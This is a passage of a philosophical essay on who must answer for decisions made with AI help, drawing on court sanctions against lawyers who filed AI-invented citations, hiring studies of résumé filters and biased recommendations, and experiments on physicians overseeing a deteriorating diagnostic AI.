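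Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in arguing that a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. If two assassins shoot a victim and it takes both bullets to kill him, each must answer for the whole death, because a death can't be divided. Someone who made a larger causal contribution might have a stronger obligation to answer, or be the right person to approach first, but answerability itself has no degrees. It does require an actual contribution. If Carol had designed a backup system that never came into operation, she would not have to answer for the crash, even if her system would also have failed.

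The claimant whose benefit was wrongly suspended could therefore question the caseworker, the manager who set the threshold, the supplier, and whoever decided which documents appear on the screen. Kiener calls this responsibility abundance and thinks it creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical but singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust.

This differs from the problem of many hands, which *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship had design faults. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to establish who was responsible for what. Kiener's dilemma would remain even if an inquiry had established that, because someone would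 still have to decide whom to question and could be accused of picking on that person.

In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) proposed that people could volunteer to answer for harm caused by AI. He argued that they can make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, much as they can give permission by consenting. He rejected an earlier proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In his view, volunteers take on only the duty to answer, and they can do so before or after the harm. The obvious objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now replies that volunteers were answerable already, and that coming forward lets others question them without injustice. This removes the unfairness to volunteers, but it doesn't help the claimant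 if nobody volunteers.

Critics can also object that a duty to explain is a poor substitute for blame. Kiener asks why we would still need blame if people regularly answered to those they had harmed, though he accepts that blame may be appropriate when their answers reveal fault. Gogoshin (2024) is also unworried by a shortage of blame. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* accepts that gaps exist but argues that AI does not threaten the goods worth wanting from our practices of praise and blame.

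### Two ways of answering for a decision

The first step of the argument for protecting autonomy was that people answer for a decision only if it expresses their own judgement. The lorry driver is not a counterexample. His decisions to take that road at that speed were entirely his own, though he didn't control the outcome. A defender of the first step can say that he answers for his driving, and that the accident merely gives the parents a reason to ask about it.

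A counterexample would have to be a decision that did not express the judgement of the person who made it. The caseworker whose system left out the payslips comes close. Her approval contributed to a wrongful suspension, and her post obliged her to guard against wrongful suspensions. She therefore satisfies both of Kiener's clauses, neither of which refers to judgement. Kiener's argument about callousness also applies to her, because the claimant would have a second grievance if she told him that the matter had nothing to do with her.

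She can tell him what she saw on the screen and what she checked, acknowledge her part and help to put things right, but without the payslips she can't justify stopping his money. Shoemaker could say that she is only reporting on the decision, not answering for it. "Answerable" can therefore mean either that a person can defend a decision with her own reasons or that she owes the people it harmed an account of her part in it. The first step is plausible with the first meaning but false with the second.

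The grounding claim still fails when these senses are distinguished, because the caseworker owes an account even though she did not decide autonomously. But the claimant may fairly want a justification too, which gives the office a reason to show the caseworker the payslips again, as we would expect if the reverse claim is true.

### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, suggests that philosophers can learn about moral responsibility by studying legal responsibility. Courts have repeatedly faced one relevant problem since 2023, when judges began to punish lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

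The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in a federal court in New York. A lawyer filed material that ChatGPT had generated, and neither his opponents nor the court could find seven of the cases in it. When the court ordered him to produce them, he asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases and handed in what it wrote. According to LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023), Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. He also made them notify their client and every judge falsely named as an author of the bogus opinions.

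Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives lawyers "a gatekeeping role", which the lawyers in this case had abandoned. The law firm Reed Smith's summary, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, explains that Castel found bad faith in the lawyer's conscious avoidance of the truth and in his false statements to the court. Castel added that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyer had told the truth soon after the first questions.

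England's High Court set out the duty more fully in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a pupil barrister, who was still in training, had signed the legal grounds for a man seeking temporary housing. She cited five cases that do not exist, one of which carried the reference number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor pointed this out, her side dismissed the mistakes as cosmetic and refused to explain them. She denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have drawn on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. In the second case, a client had used AI tools for legal research and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that do not exist, including one invented decision that bore the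 name of the judge dealing with the application.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them professionally. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they must check a trainee's work. The barrister argued that her legal principles were sound and supported by genuine cases, and compared her error to putting the wrong label on a tin with the right contents. The judges replied that this missed the point entirely, having already explained that the justice system depends on courts being able to rely on lawyers without question. A judge can't do that if the cases may be imaginary. The court treated a lack of textbooks and subscriptions as at most marginal mitigation, because she could have searched the National Archives' case-law website or visited her law library.

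Fault still mattered to the penalties. A person is in contempt of court only if they know the material is false or do not honestly believe it is true, so negligence is not enough. The solicitor plainly hadn't known and was not in contempt, but the court referred him to his regulator anyway. The barrister's conduct did meet the threshold for contempt proceedings. The court decided against proceedings partly because she was so junior and partly because they could not settle whether others had failed to train and supervise her properly. The paralegal who had sent the dismissive reply to the council gave a statement, and the internal emails showed that she had followed instructions throughout. The judges found that she was not at fault in any way. The court asked for explanations before it allocated blame, which is the order that Kiener recommends.

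### Why relying on the tool was no excuse

These warnings have not stopped the problem. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has kept a database of court documents containing AI errors since April 2023, and *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that it held 1,600 examples from 35 countries. Of these, 1,116 came from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. The database is crowd-sourced and includes people who represent themselves, so it can't show how often lawyers make these mistakes.

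American judges have rejected almost every form of reliance on the tool as an excuse. A federal appeals court said in 2026 that ignorance of the risks was certainly no longer an excuse, if it ever had been. Mondaq's *All Lawyers In Action Removed From The Record For Misuse Of AI* quotes that ruling in its account of a Mississippi case from June 2026. The judge in that case removed four lawyers, representing both sides, after finding invented citations in both sides' filings. One of the lawyers said she had not known what a hallucinated case was.

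Using more AI to check the first results does not help either. In a New York trademark case described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases were invented. The judge said that even on his own account, he would have broken Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them. To impose penalties on her own initiative, she also had to find bad faith, and she found it in his repeated refusal to verify his filings. She ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs and entered a default judgment against his client.

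Lawyers can't rely on colleagues to check their filings either. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois filing whose drafter used ChatGPT and knew that colleagues would review her work. The lead lawyer didn't regard checking cases as part of his final review. The court fined the firm $50,000 and an individual lawyer $10,000. In another New York case, a lawyer let others use his electronic credentials to file papers he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026), the court treated this as abdicating duties under Rule 11 that a lawyer cannot delegate.

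Courts expect lawyers who sign a filing to explain how they prepared it, as well as to have checked it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a judge ordered a lawyer to describe in detail how she drafted two briefs. She described only her usual process, in general terms, and said it included checking every citation by hand. The judge found this obviously false, because a manual check would have exposed the fake citations immediately, and fined her $2,500. Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* reports penalties of more than $100,000 for two lawyers who challenged the clerk's authority to demand an explanation instead of giving one. By contrast, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a Delaware judge found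 three lawyers in breach of their professional duties but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

The signature also partly solves Kiener's dilemma. A court doesn't have to question everyone who helped build the chatbot. It can question the signatory instead, and that choice is not arbitrary, because she signed the document knowing what duties came with it. But it would be unfair to stop with her if her seniors had left her unprepared. The High Court of Justice asked the barrister's regulator to consider whether her supervisors had met their obligations, and it told heads of chambers and managing partners to expect questions in future hearings about their own measures.

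A defender of the grounding claim can accept nearly all of this. The lawyers could have refused to file the citations, and they could have found out that the cases were fake. If they didn't know, it was because they had autonomously decided not to check, so they were still at fault. The rulings are therefore poor evidence for answerability without fault, but much better evidence about where the lawyer's duty to check comes from. Judges begin with what the court and the other side are entitled to rely on, and conclude that she must read the cases and judge for herself whether they support her argument. They don't derive that duty from whether the brief expressed her own judgement. A lawyer who defers to the chatbot as deeply as Ruth defers to the score has broken the duty, so her deference can't excuse her.

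The duty is also easy to meet. An invented citation may look perfect on the page, and Charlotin says the only way to know that a case exists is to check. But real cases are still in the databases, and looking one up takes minutes. Suppose instead that a lawyer checks a citation in an official database and the database is wrong. She would be in the lorry driver's position. A judge could still reasonably ask what happened, but it would be enough for her to say where and when she had looked, and punishing her would be unfair.

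The benefits caseworker can't look up in a database whether 81 is the right score. She can compare the score with the file, if the file is complete and she has time to read it. Some military decisions allow even less time for checking. The harder it is to check, the less verification can be expected of the person who signs, and the more of that duty must fall on those who chose the system and decided what she would see.

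## Hiring from a shortlist the system made

A hiring manager checking a shortlist has a harder job than a lawyer checking a citation, because the applicants she would need to check are missing from the list. In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, the philosopher Brett Karlan (2024) describes a manager, Hallie, who receives more than 250 applications for an entry-level job at a large technology company. She wants to hire someone qualified and to be fair to everyone who applied. A résumé filter that looks for markers of success in education and earlier jobs picks out 15 people. Hallie interviews six of them, and the one she hires does well.

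### Who turned down whom

Suppose that exactly 250 people applied. Hallie interviewed six, so 244 went no further. She turned down nine of those herself. The filter removed the other 235, about 96% of those rejected, and no human looked at their applications. Letting a few more people through the filter would change little. If it passed 20 and she still interviewed six, she would turn down 14 and the filter would remove 230. It would have to pass 128 before she made half of the rejections herself.

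Hallie can give ordinary reasons for rejecting the nine. For example, one of them had never dealt with customers, and the six she chose had. For the 235, she can only explain why she used a filter, which doesn't explain why any particular applicant was rejected. Maya, the caseworker, had a similar problem, but she knew her system's record and had good grounds for trusting it. In Karlan's second version of the story, Hallie tries to find out how the filter works. She can't learn this from the filter itself, and the supplier says its inner workings are a business secret. She is short of time, so she uses it anyway. She has no evidence that it is accurate and doesn't know what would count as a reason to stop using it.

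Karlan suggests that the person hiring may be unable to read every résumé herself. That seems too strong for 250 applications, which would take a little over four hours at one minute each, though reading that quickly would have its own faults. She could also read a random sample of the résumés the filter rejected. If one in ten of those applicants deserved an interview, a sample of 20 would have roughly an 88% chance of including at least one who did. Checking whether the filter treats some groups worse than others would take a much larger sample, and her employer is in a better position to do that than she is.

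Without some check of this kind, Hallie can't tell that anything is wrong, because the shortlist carries no failure signal (a sign, available at the time, that the system may be mistaken). The successful hire doesn't help either, because she never learns how the other 235 applicants would have done.

Does she owe each of them an explanation? Employers who read every résumé often don't give one. In a later article, Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by the research group MINT, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. Someone can accept that and still think an applicant who suspects discrimination should be able to get an answer from somebody.

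### A fair-minded manager and an unfair filter

Karlan is mainly interested in how the filter affects Hallie. He follows the philosopher David Brink, for whom people decide authentically when they act on ideals they sincerely and reflectively accept at the time. Hallie accepts an ideal of fairness. Karlan thinks her filter very likely removed some equally qualified people because of an irrelevant feature of their résumés, given the evidence that algorithms can worsen the biases of human recruiters. If so, her decision conflicts with her own values without her knowing it.

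Karlan keeps authenticity separate from autonomy because a person can freely and rationally choose to go against something she values. But if authenticity is part of autonomy, Hallie has lost some autonomy even though nobody forced or tricked her.

Karlan also thinks it doesn't matter whether the manager could have known that her filter was unfair. He imagines a doctor, Dahlia, who has to treat an unconscious patient whose family can't be consulted because there is none. She relies on a program that predicts what patients of this kind would want, but it is wrong about this one. Karlan thinks that her decision was inauthentic, because she is deeply committed to respecting patients' wishes, and that it is rational for her to feel some agent-regret, as the lorry driver does. This makes authenticity partly a matter of luck. Two managers with the same values could use their filters in the same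 way, and only the one whose filter happened to be fair would decide authentically.

Authenticity of this kind is a poor basis for deciding who must answer. In another of Karlan's versions, Hallie doesn't care about fairness and is happy for a human assistant to make the first cut by looking for "the right kind of people". Her decision matches her values perfectly. If people had to answer for decisions only to the extent that those decisions were authentic, this Hallie would have to answer for the unfairness and the fair-minded one would not. It makes sense to blame the uncaring manager more, but an applicant who missed an interview because of his surname has the same reason to want an explanation from either.

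Karlan doesn't say how the filter works, so his worry about it rests on general evidence. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) offers some support from a real recruitment platform. It compares recruiters searching a database of CVs by hand, an AI system matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and more human deliberation led to fairer results. One platform can't settle whether Hallie's filter is unfair, but the result suggests that a manager who stops reading résumés may choose less fairly, as well as lose the ability to give reasons.

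Karlan recommends using opaque tools sparingly, learning how they tend to go wrong, and preferring models with variables that people can read. He admits that general knowledge about filters would make Hallie more cautious, but that she still wouldn't know whether this filter matches her values. To find that out, she needs information about the process she is working in.

### What each stage of hiring has to go on

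Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, developed a method for tracing that information. Working with a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool, they spent more than ten hours interviewing its recruiters, hiring managers and technical staff, and people from the supplier. They then drew the hiring process as a network showing what information exists at each stage and which steps transform it.

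They call a question, rather than a person, answerable if the information in the network is enough to settle it. They define a role by the questions that someone in it legitimately needs to answer, what she knows about how the process works, and which details of actual cases she can see. The process is transparent to her if her knowledge and access are enough to settle all her questions, so it may be transparent to a recruiter but not to an applicant.

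The questions come from duties that existed before anyone proposed buying the tool. For example, the hiring manager is formally responsible for the appointment, so she must be able to justify it. Brännström and colleagues conclude that an automated component must not make such duties impossible to fulfil. Their method follows the same order as the reverse claim, starting with what the manager must answer for and then working out what she needs to see.

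For senior posts, the municipality's recruiter and hiring manager each read the CVs and scored them on a four-point scale, then met to agree on a shortlist. Personality tests, interviews and reference checks followed before the manager made the final choice. The tool instead interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers without using their CVs, and produces a ranking.

One option is for the municipality to use the tool only to take in applications and check mandatory requirements, leaving the recruiter and manager to assess everyone who met them. Another is to keep the meeting but replace the recruiter's and manager's scores with the tool's ranking. They would then arrive without opinions of their own. They could accept the ranking without effort, but to override it they would have to go through each candidate's detailed scores. Brännström and colleagues expect this arrangement to encourage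 automation bias. They infer this from the structure of the process, because the municipality hadn't yet installed the tool.

The municipality could also drop the meeting and set a cut-off, so that only the highest-ranked candidates went on to tests and interviews. No human would take part in excluding the rest. The manager would still exercise real judgement about the people who got through, but she couldn't reconsider anyone below the line, however carefully she judged the others. Hallie is in this position with her 235. (European law has had to deal with a similar problem in credit scoring.)

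The method also shows which questions the manager could no longer fully answer. Under the old process, she could say whether she was able to justify choosing one candidate over the others. With a ranking or a cut-off, she could do so only in part, and the question wouldn't arise for people below the cut-off, because she would never have compared them with anyone. Brännström and colleagues judge that the cut-off also prevents her from answering, for the excluded candidates, whether she can take responsibility for the decision given how it was reached. A defender of the grounding claim could conclude that she isn't responsible for those exclusions. But she would still be formally responsible for the appointment, so the municipality would be asking her to answer for a process that it had made impossible for her to defend.

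The old process had serious gaps too. The shortlisting meetings left few notes, so there was no adequate record of how the municipality had reached a decision. The tool's scores would provide at least part of one. However, outsourced human scorers scored a minority of candidates, and the tool's output didn't show which ones. This matters because the human scorers took a candidate's earlier answers into account, while the AI scored each answer separately. After the assessment, the municipality began recording its informal decisions, and the supplier had to disclose which candidates humans had scored. One of the three authors co-owns the firm that the municipality paid for the assessment, so it would be useful for other researchers to try the method.

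### Screening with a biased recommendation

Hallie can at least read the 15 résumés that reach her, but it is less certain that she would judge them independently, especially if the system also recommends some of them. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States and analyzed 1,526 screening tasks.

In each task, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, so participants had about a minute for each, to match the time pressure of real screening. The researchers had used ratings from 40 other people to select work histories of similar quality for these four. Two were White men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), with race indicated by names and membership of student and ethnic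 associations. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose him. In the remaining tasks, participants had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, which showed which group they had favoured.

Half of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as construction manager, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper. Participants first chose without recommendations, then completed three more tasks, in random order, with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The moderate bias either copied the rate at which real language models had preferred White candidates or reversed it.

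The table gives the estimated probability that participants chose two White candidates and one from the other group. The figures in brackets are the proportions of recommendations that favoured White candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 48.8% (50%) | 53.7% (50%) |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75.0% (73.7%) | 70.4% (76.5%) |
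| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25.0% (26.3%) | 22.7% (23.5%) |
| White candidates only | 90.4% (100%) | 84.8% (100%) |
| Other group only | 9.3% (0%) | 13.8% (0%) |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices didn't differ significantly from the recommendations. When the recommendations were completely one-sided, participants resisted slightly, by 9 to 15 percentage points.

A result of 90% means that two of the three chosen candidates were White in 90% of selections, not that 90% of all chosen candidates were White. Anyone who accepted both one-sided recommendations and avoided the unqualified candidate would automatically produce such a majority. The qualified candidates were also about equally good, so it wasn't foolish to let a recommendation break the tie. Participants may have used their judgement, found little difference between the candidates and followed the recommendation,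 which would be a milder loss of autonomy than ignoring clear evidence. But if thousands of managers break ties in favour of the same group, other candidates lose a great many interviews.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening. The test estimates unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status, from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Taking it first increased the selection of candidates who didn't fit the job's stereotype by up to 13%. This effect is across all participants' choices, with and without recommendations, so it doesn't show that the test made them less inclined to follow a biased tool. None of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, which further weakens the evidence for the test as a remedy.

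Participants who thought the recommendations were good or important tended to follow them more. Neither hiring experience nor participants' own racial associations made a detectable difference. A low opinion of the recommendations only partly protected participants from their influence. Among those who called the recommendations poor, one-sided recommendations of non-White candidates for high-status jobs still cut the preference for White candidates by 44.6%. People who called the recommendations unimportant shifted by only 4% on average when one-sided recommendations matched the stereotypes, but by 49.3% when the recommendations went against the stereotypes. These results come from an exploratory analysis, which Wilson and colleagues used to find questions for further study.

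Nobody made the participants answer for their choices. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says that people have agency when they work with AI, but she doesn't want to place all the responsibility on them. She says the scientists who build the systems know the risks and need to reduce the bias. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* adds that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately identify and correct the bias that enters their own decisions.

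The experiment supports this for people who choose quickly and never have to explain themselves. It doesn't test whether they would follow the tool less closely if they knew a rejected candidate could ask them why. An experiment that added a duty to answer would be very useful for testing the reverse claim, that such a duty gives people reason to exercise their judgement. Participants would need more than four minutes for it to be a fair test.

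### Changes of mind that nobody notices

Karlan's Hallie still cares about fairness after using the filter, though her decisions may not reflect it. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) draw on two experiments from 2023 and worry that working with such a tool could change the user's values.

Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a writing assistant that was biased for or against it. These participants were more likely to write posts that leaned the assistant's way, and to express similar opinions when asked afterwards. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30% when it didn't. Vicente and Matute had people classify medical images, some with help from a biased AI. Those with help made more errors in the direction of the bias than those without, and continued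 to make more errors in a second task without the AI. The more they trusted the AI, the more errors they made.

Neither experiment quite shows a lasting change in values. Opinions given straight after a writing task may soon fade, and people can misclassify an image by mistake without any change in what they care about. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the participants did only one task without the AI's help, and they only postulate that value changes build up over repeated use. The résumé experiment adds some later evidence about whether people notice the influence, because people who called the recommendations unimportant sometimes followed them anyway. It provides little evidence about how long the influence lasts, since the task without recommendations always came first.

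Suppose, though, that such changes do build up. After three years of seeing only the résumés that her filter selects, Hallie may come to think that a good candidate has an unbroken career and a degree from a famous university, and she would probably attribute this view to experience. Her decisions would match her values, so she would pass Karlan's test of authenticity. Buijsman and colleagues think that the test should also cover how she acquired those values. If a person can't become aware that her values have changed, she can't judge whether a new value fits her deepest commitments and has no opportunity to endorse or reject it, so it isn't authentically hers.

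Most people in the experiments didn't notice the changes, but this argument holds only if Hallie is unable to notice hers. The difference matters because Buijsman and colleagues require only that awareness be possible in principle. Some people in the writing experiment spotted the bias, and others might have if someone had warned them. Hallie's employer could tell her what the filter favours and show her how her choices have changed since she began using it. Whether the change stays hidden from her therefore depends a good deal on what her employer and the supplier choose to tell her.

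### Colleagues and training influence people too

Most people pick up values at work without noticing. Hallie's first boss may have preferred confident talkers, and she may have absorbed the preference by sitting beside him in interviews. If unnoticed influence makes a value inauthentic, few professional values are authentic, and it is unclear why influence from software deserves special concern.

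Karlan answers that people can give reasons for their choices, which software often can't do. In one version of his story, Hallie has a human assistant instead of a filter and notices that all the chosen résumés have white-sounding names and degrees from elite private colleges. She asks the assistant why, which she couldn't have done with the filter. The assistant says that these are the right kind of people, and Hallie, appalled, refuses to use the list.

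This is a good reply for advice she knows she is receiving, but not for the boss's influence, because she never noticed there was anything to ask him about. Software can even be easier to check than a boss. An employer can give a filter the same résumé under two different names and compare the results, but nobody can run that test on a man who trained her ten years ago.

Another of Karlan's examples suggests that noticing isn't the main issue. Georgia, a philosophy graduate student, searches online for advice about switching to law. In one version, a group of law schools has secretly paid the search company to promote articles in favour of law school. In the other, the search engine finds the same articles without being paid to. Karlan thinks the payment makes her decision inauthentic, but he doesn't want to condemn the ordinary search in the same way. Georgia reads and notices the same things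 in both versions. The difference is that in the first, the law schools steered her for their own ends. A supplier that only trained its filter on past hires isn't doing that, though one that knew about a bias and used business secrecy to hide it would be closer to the law schools.

Unnoticed influence doesn't always make a value inauthentic, as the objection says, but that doesn't excuse Hallie's employer for leaving things as they are. An applicant she unfairly overlooks has the same complaint whether Hallie learned her preferences from her boss or from the filter. The filter may also do more damage than a boss, because bosses at different firms have different tastes. Someone whom one manager overlooks may appeal to another, but if many firms buy the same filter, he will meet the same bias at all of them.

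To check Hallie as well as the filter, her employer would need to have her score a random sample of applications before she sees the filter's results, much as the municipality's managers scored CVs before their meetings. Buijsman and colleagues similarly recommend giving people their own work instead of asking them to correct a system's output. If her scores and the filter's often differed, her employer would have to find out which were wrong, and Hallie would have her own reasons to contribute.

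## Physicians and an AI that stops being reliable

Hallie couldn't check the applicants her filter had removed, but a physician who listens to a heart recording with an AI's recommendation on the screen can judge the evidence herself and is free to overrule the AI. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone uses them (BMJ, 2026). Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested how well physicians do this when the AI gets steadily worse, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

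### Forty heart sounds

Each of 48 physicians listened to 40 recordings, in four blocks of ten, and classified every one as normal or abnormal. They could replay a recording as often as they liked. They had read that the AI was right 96% of the time in validation tests. The researchers edited its recommendations by hand to produce the errors shown in the table.

| Block | AI's correct answers | Normal sounds it called abnormal | Abnormal sounds it called normal | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
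|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 81.5% |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 | above 60% |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 | above 50% |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 | 58.3% |

The screen also showed a graph of each sound. In the last block, the researchers paired every sound with the graph of a different recording as a further hint that something had gone badly wrong.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing. People who see the advice first may only look for confirmation of it, and the hope is that people who have already committed to an answer will treat the advice as one more piece of evidence. Schlicker and colleagues therefore predicted that the physicians who judged first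 would catch more of the AI's errors.

Over the whole experiment, physicians who judged first did about as well as those who saw the AI's advice first. In the last block, those who judged first got 52.1% right, against 64.6% for the other group. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely within groups, so this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't support the prediction that judging first would help.

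In the last block every recommendation was wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake a physician made was also an agreement with the AI. Physicians who had judged first ended up agreeing with it on 48% of the sounds. They would have made some of these mistakes without the AI. But the accuracy of their first answers didn't change significantly during the experiment, and from the second block onwards physicians did worse with the AI than without it, so some of them must have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

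In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81.5%, so the physicians would have done better by accepting all of the AI's recommendations. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the human alone. The physicians didn't meet the first standard while the AI was reliable, and they didn't meet the second after it became unreliable.

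After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than trust in the AI did, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who disagreed with a system advertised as 96% accurate began to question their own hearing.

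The sample was fairly junior, with 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors all counted as physicians, though experience made no difference to the results. They judged isolated sounds without a patient or any vital signs. Few real systems drop from 90% reliability to zero within 40 cases. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could explain part of the decline. In the last block, the effect of the wrong recommendations can't be separated from that of the mismatched graphs.

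### Why so few physicians noticed

The decline was hard to see. Suppose a physician gets 80% of the sounds right on her own (an invented figure) and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. When the AI is right 90% of the time, she will disagree with it on 26% of the sounds: 8% where she is right and 18% where the AI is right. When its accuracy drops to 60%, she will disagree on 44%. In a block of ten, her disagreements rise from two or three to four or five. She could easily put that down to chance or a run of difficult recordings, and she can't tell from a disagreement alone who is wrong.

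Buijsman and colleagues explain why this matters for autonomy within a field of skill. People who use a tool well usually don't think about it, but they need to know when to stop and examine it. Most tools help them with this. A radiographer running an MRI scanner can see that a patient is not holding their breath, and pauses the scan because she knows the image would be useless. Pilots memorize what each warning light means. When a new automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max failed in ways that pilots could not diagnose, people rightly treated the missing information as a design error. AI systems usually lack such signals. In the heart-sounds study, the word "normal" looked the same on the screen whether it was right or wrong.

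The ability at risk is metacognition, by which people monitor and steer their own thinking. A physician replays the recording when she feels doubt and moves on when she feels at ease. If these feelings no longer match how likely she is to be right, she can't tell whether her decisions are serving her patients, however good her hearing is. Buijsman and colleagues count this as a loss of competence, and so of autonomy. A user who can't tell good output from bad may follow bad advice, and she may also ignore advice that would have helped her, as the physicians did in the first block.

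The results fit this account well, with one complication. The physicians felt more doubt as the AI got worse, but much of that doubt was about their own answers. The mismatched graphs in the last block were a kind of failure signal, yet many physicians still followed the AI. A sign of failure probably helps only people who have learned what it means, as pilots and radiographers have.

Physicians followed bad advice from computers long before the current systems. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of the wrong advice about mammograms. The figure for the last block of heart sounds is about 42%.

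*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a later mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which found a larger effect. The researchers gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the "AI", and it erred far more often than a system in clinical use would, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary screening. But the experiment suggests that expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions.

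Physicians may be as susceptible to wrong advice from people as from machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. It did about as much harm either way. An employer that replaced the AI with a senior colleague would not necessarily get more independent diagnoses.

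### Does skill fade with use?

Buijsman and colleagues also worry that, over years, a person who seldom does a task unaided may lose the knowledge it needs, or keep the knowledge but lose the confidence to rely on it. They cite financial professionals who said they knew less about their customers and procedures as they relied more on AI, and auditors who performed worse than equally experienced colleagues after working mainly with audit software. People may also fail to learn in the first place. In one study, students given AI prompts wrote better feedback on each other's work, but their comments became shorter and more generic when the prompts stopped.

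Calculators have made most people worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters, because calculators hardly ever fail and a serious failure is usually easy to spot. But a physician who is supposed to catch an AI's errors needs the very skill that the AI makes it unnecessary to practise.

The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. As Sánchez reports, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection system with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. The two periods involved different patients, who were not randomly assigned, so something other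 than the AI could have caused the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of procedures beforehand, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the improvement with the AI was statistically significant, but the difference between the first and last phases was not. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

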